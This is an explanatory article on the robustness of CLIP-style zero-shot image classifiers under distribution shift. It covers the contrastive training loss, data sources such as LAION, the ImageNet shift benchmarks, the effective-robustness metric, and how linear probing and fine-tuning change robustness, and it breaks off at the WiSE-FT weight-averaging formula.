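# Robustness of CLIP-style zero-shot vision models and the influence of their training data on accuracy and bias

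## Zero-shot image classifiers and how their robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one category from a list, such as "dog", "teapot" or "lighthouse". Through the 2010s researchers usually built one by paying people to label a large set of photographs and then training a neural network to reproduce the labels. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training the model on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, which means that it sorts images into categories a user lists in ordinary words, with no training on labelled examples of the task. The term "CLIP-style model" covers CLIP and the models other groups have since trained by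 the same method.

Classifiers tend to lose accuracy under distribution shift, which occurs when test images differ systematically from the training images or the usual benchmark. CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models on several such tests. Researchers have since debated how much of this robustness comes from the training method and how much from the data. Models can also learn shortcuts and social bias from their training data.

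### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

A CLIP-style model has two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Similarity here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

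Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each caption word for word. It learned slowly because very different texts can accompany the same picture. They then switched to an easier task, picking the right caption from a batch of candidates. This was about four times as efficient as a simpler baseline that predicted a caption's words in no particular order, measured by zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark.

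Take a batch of N image–caption pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and let $k$ be a positive multiplier that the model learns along with everything else (its inverse is the "temperature"). The score of image $i$ with caption $j$ is $s_{ij} = k\,(u_i \cdot v_j)$, and the contrastive loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

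$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$, out of all images in the batch. The loss is low when both are close to 1.

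Suppose the batch holds three pairs: a dog on a beach, a teapot, and a lighthouse above a beach. With $k = 10$ and invented similarities between 0.05 and 0.30, the scores might look like this:

| | "my dog at the beach" | "blue teapot" | "lighthouse at dusk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Teapot photo | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Lighthouse photo | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The exponentials of the dog photo's three scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, so its own caption gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, and adds −log 0.67 = 0.41 to the sum. The teapot photo's caption gets 0.79, which adds 0.24. The lighthouse photo scores higher with the dog's caption than with its own, presumably because of the sand, so its own caption gets only 0.35, which adds 1.05. Computing probabilities down the columns instead gives the correct images for the three captions 0.57, 0.82 and 0.42, which add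 0.55, 0.20 and 0.86. The average of the six terms is 0.55. A model that gave every pairing the same score would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10. Training then changes both encoders slightly to lower the loss, here mostly by raising the lighthouse photo's score of 2.0 with its own caption and lowering its score of 2.5 with the dog's.

OpenAI used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so only 32,768 of the more than one billion possible pairings at each step are correct. In a batch that large, some wrong captions will be nearly right, so the encoders have to capture fairly fine distinctions. However, the loss does not separate an object from its surroundings, so if a beach helps to identify the right caption, the loss rewards the encoders for using it.

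### From a list of class names to a classifier

To classify an image, the user writes each class name into a short text, or prompt, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a teapot". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the image, and the model picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. The model computes the text vectors once for each list of class names and then uses them as the weights of a linear classifier, so the user can change the task by changing the list.

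The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, and a "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a dog, but the name alone doesn't give the text encoder that context. Bare names also differ from captions on the web, which are rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name. Averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates ("a photo of a big …", "a photo of a small …") added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's labels, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs.

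In computer vision, "zero-shot" usually refers to recognising categories that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues use the term in a weaker sense, for datasets that the model did not train on, without claiming that the categories are new. CLIP's training data, for example, almost certainly included many captioned pictures of dogs.

### Where the image–caption pairs come from

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so outside researchers cannot check what it contains. The company says it searched public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. The queries began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI then added common two-word phrases, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and every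 remaining entry in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the search also covered ImageNet's subjects. The dataset was still private when *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) appeared, and most replications use public substitutes.

One substitute is YFCC100M, a collection of about 99 million photographs and a million videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its text is poor, since many titles are automatic file names and many "descriptions" list camera exposure settings. Radford and colleagues kept only the photographs with a title or description in natural English, which left about 15 million. This subset, YFCC-15M, is small by the standards of the field, but researchers can inspect it, and training on it takes little enough compute for controlled experiments.

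The larger substitutes come from LAION, a group that assembles open datasets. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted every image with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is a description that a web page stores for when an image can't be displayed or a visitor uses a screen reader. They dropped texts of fewer than five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and duplicates. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each remaining image and its text, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained. LAION distributes the images' web addresses and metadata, and users download the images themselves.

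A year later, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure on a larger scale in *LAION-5B*, with a slightly looser threshold of 0.28 for English text. The CLIP filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs. The 2.32 billion pairs with English captions form LAION-2B.

Schuhmann and colleagues report that models trained on LAION-400M match or come close to OpenAI's own across a range of tests, so the method does not depend on OpenAI's particular collection. But the two collections are not independent, because a pair enters LAION only if an existing CLIP model rates its image and text as a match. Any blind spot in that model carries over into the data for its successors. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) identifies this as the main filtering step for both LAION and the later DataComp datasets, and researchers now study what it removes.

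### ImageNet and five shifted versions

Researchers usually use the ImageNet validation set as the reference test set. It contains 50,000 photographs, largely from Flickr, in 1,000 classes. Distribution shifts relative to it are either synthetic, produced by altering existing images (for instance by adding noise, blur or artificial fog), or natural, arising from newly collected, unaltered images. Studies of CLIP repeatedly use the same five natural shifts.

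| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New Flickr photographs, same procedure as ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, cartoons, toys, origami and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 (of its own 313) | Household objects in unusual positions |

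ImageNetV2 began as an attempt to replicate ImageNet's test set exactly. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected Flickr images from about the same upload period as the originals and gave the original labelling instructions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across models from a decade of research. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones, which suggests that tuning to the old test images did not cause the drop, since the newest models had been tuned the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and showed that choosing only the easiest candidates restored the original accuracies almost exactly. How much of the drop is real is still disputed. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks,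 Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Engstrom and others that the drop is under 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how the images were selected.

Two of the sets change the style of the image. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricting the results to black and white, and removing irrelevant images by hand. If fewer than 50 images remained for a class, they added flipped and rotated copies. ImageNet-R (R for renditions) has a wider range of styles. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected it mainly from Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", and both Mechanical Turk workers and graduate students checked the images. It also includes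 line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two sets are not fully independent. ImageNet's original annotators were told to exclude paintings and drawings, so a model trained only on ImageNet has seen almost no renditions. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

ObjectNet varies the scene but not the style of the images. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, so a chair might be on its side or a teapot on a bed. This breaks the usual link between an object and its setting, and performance fell by 40 to 45%. The set has no matching training data, and its terms of use forbid training on the images. It has its own bias, because it contains only movable indoor objects of moderate size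 that many people own, as *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out.

Unlike the other test sets, ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because models misclassified them. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs from Flickr, the nature-observation site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran them through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They discarded an image if the classifiers got it right in any of ten crops, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925. The team then limited how often any one confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear images from these by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the selection, classifies about 2% correctly.

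### Effective and relative robustness

Comparing two models by their accuracy on a shifted test set mixes up their robustness to the shift with their accuracy before it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but only because it started 10 points ahead. It lost 14 points under the shift, while the first lost 5.

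To separate the two, one has to know what shifted accuracy to expect from a model of a given reference accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and plotted each model as a point, with reference accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. For the 78 standard models, meaning those trained only on ImageNet's usual training set and with no special technique for robustness, the points lie close to a straight line once both accuracies have gone through the logit transform:

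$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point represents a larger relative change. This scale was chosen because it gave the best linear fits. Rounded to two decimals, $r^2$ is 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet.

The line gives a baseline function $\beta$, which takes a reference accuracy $x$ and returns the shifted accuracy that a standard model would have:

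$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w \cdot \operatorname{logit}(x) + b$$

where the slope $w$ and offset $b$ come from the standard models alone, with a separate fit for each shifted test set. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that line, measured in ordinary accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the reference test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test set. A standard model has a $\rho$ of about zero, regardless of its accuracy.

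Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, give figures that illustrate the calculation. A typical ImageNet model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet drops 12 points on ImageNetV2, so $\beta(75\%)$ is about 63%. (The simpler line that Recht and colleagues fitted to untransformed accuracies gives the same answer, 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 ≈ 63.) A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy drops only about 6 points, to 69%, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63, or about 6 points. Among the models in the 2020 collection that were at least as accurate as a ResNet-50, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 2.1 points.

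ImageNet-A does not fit this scheme. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above the ResNet-50's accuracy, Taori and colleagues found that each further point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The slope changes there because ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. Weaker models mostly get them wrong too, while stronger models get many of them right, so rapid progress on ImageNet-A looks more impressive than it is. Because a single straight line would misstate the baseline on both sides of this change, Taori and colleagues fitted two lines. Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their plots.

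Effective robustness can mislead if taken alone, since a technique could lift a model above the line simply by ruining its reference accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a modified model $f'$ with the model $f$ it came from:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst frame from a run of near-identical video frames. But average relative robustness on the same test, for ResNet-50 networks, was −8.5 points. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than their modest reference accuracy would predict, but they still scored lower on the test than the untreated networks.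 A model can also gain relative robustness without any effective robustness. If a change raises its ImageNet accuracy from 75% to 80%, the straight-line fit for ImageNetV2 predicts a gain of about 5.5 points there, and a model that gains exactly that much has no effective robustness. Relative robustness compares a model before and after a change, so it suits studies that adapt an existing CLIP model. Comparisons between CLIP and models trained on ImageNet rely mainly on effective robustness.

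By these measures, most of the field's techniques had achieved little before CLIP. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24), and resistance to adversarial pixel changes did not predict it at all (−0.05). Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did so unevenly. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection fell slightly below the line. Quantity alone does not seem to improve effective robustness, at least within ImageNet. When Taori and colleagues cut its training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line.

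A high $\rho$ is not enough to tell why a model is above the baseline. On ImageNet-R, some models with extra training data scored up to 29.1 points above it. Taori and colleagues warn that the extra data, a billion Instagram images in several cases, may contain the renditions that ImageNet left out, so these models may have done well because they had trained on similar images. The value of $\rho$ also depends on the reference test set. When ImageNet is the reference, the baseline models have trained on images of the same kind and CLIP has not. Later work disputes the choice of ImageNet as the reference.

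## The 2021 measurement of CLIP on seven shifted test sets

Radford and colleagues used the method that Taori and colleagues had introduced a year earlier to compare CLIP's robustness with that of the ImageNet models from the earlier study. Some of these models had only standard ImageNet training, some used a technique meant to improve robustness, and some had trained on extra data. Almost all had trained on ImageNet's labels at some stage, but CLIP had not, so it was a useful test of whether models lose accuracy under shift because they have adapted to one dataset.

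Five of the seven test sets are the shifted versions of ImageNet described above. The other two, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, contain video frames and have two scores each. One is accuracy on single frames. The other counts a frame as correct only if the model also correctly classifies the similar frames within ten frames of it. Radford and colleagues averaged the two scores, then averaged across the seven test sets. They calculated the reference accuracy on only the ImageNet classes that each test set covers, since 200 classes are easier to tell apart than 1,000.

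### CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy

By this measure, a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. Every zero-shot CLIP model did much better on the shifted sets than its ImageNet accuracy would predict, shrinking the gap between ImageNet and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. On the individual test sets, Radford and colleagues compared a ResNet-101 with their best CLIP model, a vision transformer that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet.

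| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The two models have the same reference accuracy and the ResNet-101 is a standard ImageNet model, so the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2 it is 5.8 points, well above the best earlier result of 2.1. CLIP still loses accuracy under shift, but less than the ResNet-101 does. On ImageNet-Sketch, for example, CLIP loses 16 points and the ResNet-101 loses 51.

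The difference on ImageNet-A is the least informative of the five, because a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the networks used to select its photographs. This selection put the ResNet-101 at a disadvantage, but not CLIP. CLIP's average lead across the five shifted sets in the table is 41 points. Without ImageNet-A it is 33 points, still far more than any earlier technique had achieved.

Some of CLIP's advantage on the seven-set average comes from the labels. The classes in the two video sets are broader than ImageNet's, so an ImageNet model has to pool its predictions over the ImageNet classes that seem to fit each one. For "person" in YouTube-BB, those are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. With CLIP, the user can write "person". Radford and colleagues found that using each dataset's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 points compared with pooling over ImageNet's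 classes. The gain was 26.9 points on YouTube-BB, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid, 2.3 on ObjectNet and zero on the other four. This is a practical benefit of zero-shot classification, but it comes from class names that fit the dataset better and would appear even if the image encoder were no more robust.

### The argument from not training on ImageNet

Radford and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that a model trained on a dataset can learn regularities that hold only within it, perhaps because of how the dataset's makers searched for images or which photographs they rejected. These regularities help the model on a test set collected in the same way, but not on images from elsewhere. A zero-shot model was not trained on the dataset, so it cannot have learned them. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, compares ImageNet models to a student who revises only from past exam papers.

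Radford and colleagues point out in a footnote that this argument has a limit, because a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns that its training data share with the test set. If most camels in both web pictures and a test set stand on sand, CLIP can use the sand to recognise them, and the test will not reveal this. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness the more the test set resembles the web in such respects.

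Radford and colleagues are cautious about attributing the result to zero-shot classification, because CLIP also differs from the ImageNet models in learning from text and in the size and variety of its training data. Any of these differences could explain the result. As a first attempt to separate them, they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labels, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered the average on the shifted sets. This fits the zero-shot explanation but does not rule out the others. They also acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing CLIP, which someone with a truly new task could not do.

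### The search for leaked test images

A more mundane explanation would be that CLIP had seen the test images during training. Its training set contained 400 million images from the web, so it almost certainly included some copies. To remove them before training, Radford and colleagues would have had to know every test set in advance, so they instead estimated how much the copies affected the results.

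They ran a duplicate detector on 35 evaluation datasets and inspected the closest matches by hand to set a similarity threshold for each. This split every dataset into an "overlap" part, whose images had a near-copy in the training data, and a "clean" part. They then took a CLIP model with a large ResNet as its image encoder and compared its accuracy on the whole dataset with its accuracy on the clean part. If $o$ is the share of images in the overlap part, the difference is

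$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} = o\,(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{overlap}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

A positive difference is an estimate of how much the copies inflated the reported score. Under the formula, a small overlap also limits the possible inflation. At the median overlap of 2.2% (the mean was 3.2%), a model that scores 70% on clean images would gain only 0.022 × 30, or about 0.7 points, even with perfect accuracy on the copies.

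The measured effects were even smaller. Nine datasets had no detected overlap, and only seven scores moved by more than 0.1 points, two of them significantly in the statistical sense. The largest estimated inflation was 0.6 points, on the bird dataset Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images had a near-copy in the training data. Country211, a test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap at 21.5% but gained only 0.2 points. The captions of the copied photographs often did not mention the location, so training on them helped little.

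Radford and colleagues describe two weaknesses in these estimates. They could not check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. The overlap and clean parts may also differ in difficulty, which can hide or mimic inflated accuracy. In the video dataset Kinetics-700, for example, many of the "copies" were plain black transition frames, on which accuracy was poor. Outside researchers do not have CLIP's training data, so they have counted duplicates in LAION instead.

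Even so, leaked copies are not a plausible explanation for most of the gains in the table. The clearest case is ObjectNet, where CLIP leads by nearly 40 points. Radford and colleagues list it among the datasets guaranteed to have no overlap, because its images are newer than CLIP's training data. However, the overlap check looks only for copies of particular images (sample contamination), not for other images in the same style (domain contamination). It would not flag a training set that had many sketches but no images from ImageNet-Sketch.

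### Handwritten digits

CLIP did badly on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits that is one of the easiest tests in machine learning. People classify 99.75% of the images correctly, while zero-shot CLIP classified 88% correctly. Even logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, does better than CLIP when trained on MNIST's raw pixel values. The comparison is not quite even, because the linear classifier is trained on labelled digits and zero-shot CLIP is not. But CLIP recognizes digitally rendered text well, so one might expect it to recognize handwriting too.

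Radford and colleagues searched the training data for images that resemble MNIST's digits and found almost none. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation. It avoids the problem as long as its training data are varied enough to include something like each test image, and MNIST shows that this condition fails easily. This changes how to read the earlier table, because ImageNet-R is a large shift for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs but may be only a small one for a model trained on the web.

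### Scores on the same test sets in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy has risen a good deal since 2021. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of Google DeepMind models trained on 10 billion images. Their loss differs from CLIP's by classifying each pairing of an image and a text in a batch separately as matching or not, and their training adds further tasks such as writing captions. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and was trained on 5.4 billion image–text pairs, then briefly on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for the five sets of still images.

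| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | ObjectNet | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best model of 2021 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 72.3 | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 78.2 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 91.7 | 55.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 88.0 | 96.6 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 96.5 | 92.6 |

ImageNet-R is now close to saturated. The two large models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but only on the classes that the two datasets share. Perception Encoder gets 79.0% on all of ObjectNet's classes. Some of the remaining errors on ImageNet are due to incorrect labels. The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 85.0% with the original labels and 88.5% with a corrected set called ReaL.

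*Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher ImageNet accuracy, 89.3%, for a later Meta model trained on Facebook and Instagram posts, but does not label the figure as zero-shot. One of the paper's smaller models reaches 80.0% zero-shot and 87.4% with a linear classifier, so the 89.3% is probably not comparable with the table. The paper also reports that ImageNet accuracy can fall while performance in use improves. Replacing the text encoder with a language model lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 77.1% but raised the score for matching Facebook videos to advertisements from 70.8% to 75.0%.

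Accuracy rose on ImageNet as well as on the shifted sets, so effective robustness may not have risen. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet models allows a rough check on ImageNetV2. For Perception Encoder, the line predicts 1.11 × 85.4 − 20.2, or 74.6%, and the model scores 80.2%, 5.6 points higher. The largest SigLIP 2 model is also about 5.6 points above the line, and the best CLIP model of 2021 was 5.7 points above it. Differences of a tenth of a point mean little here, because the calculation extends the line to accuracies that few of the original models reached. But the gain of about ten points on ImageNetV2 since 2021 seems to be what the gain on ImageNet would predict, with no increase in effective robustness.

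The evidence from the other sets is harder to interpret because there is no comparable line at 85% accuracy. The 2021 CLIP model with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet does allow one comparison at equal accuracy. It also scored 85.4% on ImageNet, but only about 66% on ObjectNet and 57% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 20 points below Perception Encoder on each. Zero-shot models therefore still have a large advantage over a model fitted to ImageNet. It is unclear whether that advantage has grown since 2021, partly because scores near 100% leave less room for it.

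A model can be more accurate than another on ImageNet and still less accurate on a shifted set. The base-size SigLIP 2 model beats the best CLIP model of 2021 on ImageNet and on four of the shifted sets, but scores 22 points lower on ImageNet-A. It is a smaller network and takes smaller images than the CLIP model, and larger SigLIP 2 models do far better on ImageNet-A.

Bolya and colleagues use "robustness" differently, to mean average accuracy over ImageNet and the five shifted sets. They kept the training data and the amount of computation fixed and changed the training procedure one step at a time. Five of the changes, including larger batches and a higher final image resolution, together raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points and the average by 5.0. They infer that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while better training methods can also improve robustness. They may be right, but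 some of the difference between the two gains would appear without any effective robustness, because standard models also gain more on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A than on ImageNet as they improve.

Tschannen and colleagues also compare MetaCLIP and DFN, whose image encoders are the same size and take images of the same resolution. MetaCLIP's training pairs were selected by their text alone, while DFN's were selected with a filtering network that had itself trained on ImageNet, among other datasets. DFN scores 3.0 points higher than MetaCLIP on ImageNet and 3.1 higher on ImageNetV2, which follows ImageNet's collection procedure, but only 0.2 higher on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. This pattern recalls the original argument about ImageNet, even though DFN is a zero-shot model in the usual sense. The two models differ in other respects as well, so this is not a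 controlled experiment.

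## How adapting CLIP to one dataset changes its robustness

A user with labelled images can adapt CLIP to a task by training it further. Linear probing, the method that needs the least compute, freezes the image encoder and fits a linear classifier to its vectors. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder. Both methods usually raise accuracy on the labelled dataset, but they often make CLIP less robust than it was zero-shot.

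### Linear probes and few-shot classifiers

Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to their best model's vectors, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which follows ImageNet's collection procedure. But it fell on the other four sets of still images, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The two video sets showed no significant change. The classifier seems to have learned mostly about photographs like ImageNet's.

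Even the gain on ImageNetV2 is no more than a standard model would achieve. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the baseline for this test set as

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = 0.9225\,\operatorname{logit}(x) - 0.4896$$

By this formula, zero-shot CLIP has an effective robustness of 5.9 points. At the linear probe's ImageNet accuracy of 85.4%, the formula predicts 75.8% on ImageNetV2, and the probe scores 75.9%, which leaves 0.1 points. (The simpler line through untransformed accuracies leaves 1.3.)

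Radford and colleagues say this adaptation removes almost all of CLIP's advantage over earlier models, which is true for ImageNetV2 but overstated for the other sets. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fitted a baseline to the average of the five shifted sets of still images. By their formula, the linear probe's effective robustness is about 25 points, down from 38 for the zero-shot model.

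Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to between 1 and 128 labelled ImageNet images per class. These few-shot classifiers were more robust than existing ImageNet models, but the advantage gradually shrank as the number of images grew. Zero-shot CLIP was also notably more robust than a few-shot classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. The zero-shot and few-shot classifiers use the same frozen image encoder and differ only in their final weights, which come from class names for zero-shot and from ImageNet images for few-shot, so some of zero-shot CLIP's robustness must come from its text-based classifier.

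### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

Radford and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning the encoder would have the same effect. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) shows that the effect can be worse. The same CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, reached 86.2% accuracy there, one point more than the paper's own linear probe. But its average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%, compared with 72.6% for the probe. The largest drop was on ImageNet-A, from 77.7% to 65.4%.

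Such losses are hard to detect from ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates (the size of each training step) that differed by a factor of ten on a smaller CLIP model. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. They mainly used image classifiers that Google had pre-trained on up to 300 million labelled images. During fine-tuning on ImageNet, effective robustness rose and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, although some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Accuracy on the shifted images could keep rising during the decline, but by less than the gain on ImageNet would predict. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness.

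One of these classifiers had no text encoder, yet it matched CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 before any fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues used it without ImageNet's labels by mapping its existing classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, so the comparison is not exact, but the result suggests that learning from captions is not necessary for this kind of robustness.

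Andreassen and colleagues tested whether the decline occurs because the network forgets what it learned in pre-training, and found that reducing the forgetting did not improve robustness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness on a shifted version of CIFAR-10 did not improve.

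*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a more specific mechanism. Fine-tuning often starts with a randomly initialised classifier on top of a good encoder. While the classifier is still poor, its errors cause large changes in the encoder. These mostly affect the features that the training images use, while features that matter for other kinds of image change little. The final classifier fits the altered features but is poorly matched to the others. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a simplified two-layer linear network.

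One remedy is to fit the classifier with the encoder frozen, then fine-tune both together. The encoder changes less because the classifier's errors are already small when fine-tuning begins. Across ten shifted test sets, average accuracy was 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.2% with linear probing (the first step alone) and 68.9% with the two-step method. The two-step method also had the highest average accuracy on unshifted images, 85.7%. The gap between fine-tuning and linear probing was especially wide on ImageNet-R, where fine-tuning scored 52.4% and linear probing 70.6%.

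Starting from a random classifier cannot fully explain the loss of robustness, because Wortsman and colleagues started from the weights that CLIP's text encoder produces, which already work well, and still lost 12 points on ImageNet-A. Full fine-tuning can also leave a model more robust than linear probing does. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of adapting pre-trained models across six visual domains, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Full fine-tuning had the highest average robustness to other domains, 73%, and linear probing the lowest, 61%. Freezing the encoder helps only if its features already separate the classes. If they don't, as may be the case for quick drawings, changing the encoder can do more good than harm.

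### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple repair called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). Let $\theta_0$ be all the weights of the zero-shot model, including its text-derived classifier, and $\theta_1$ the same weights after fine-tuning. The new model uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

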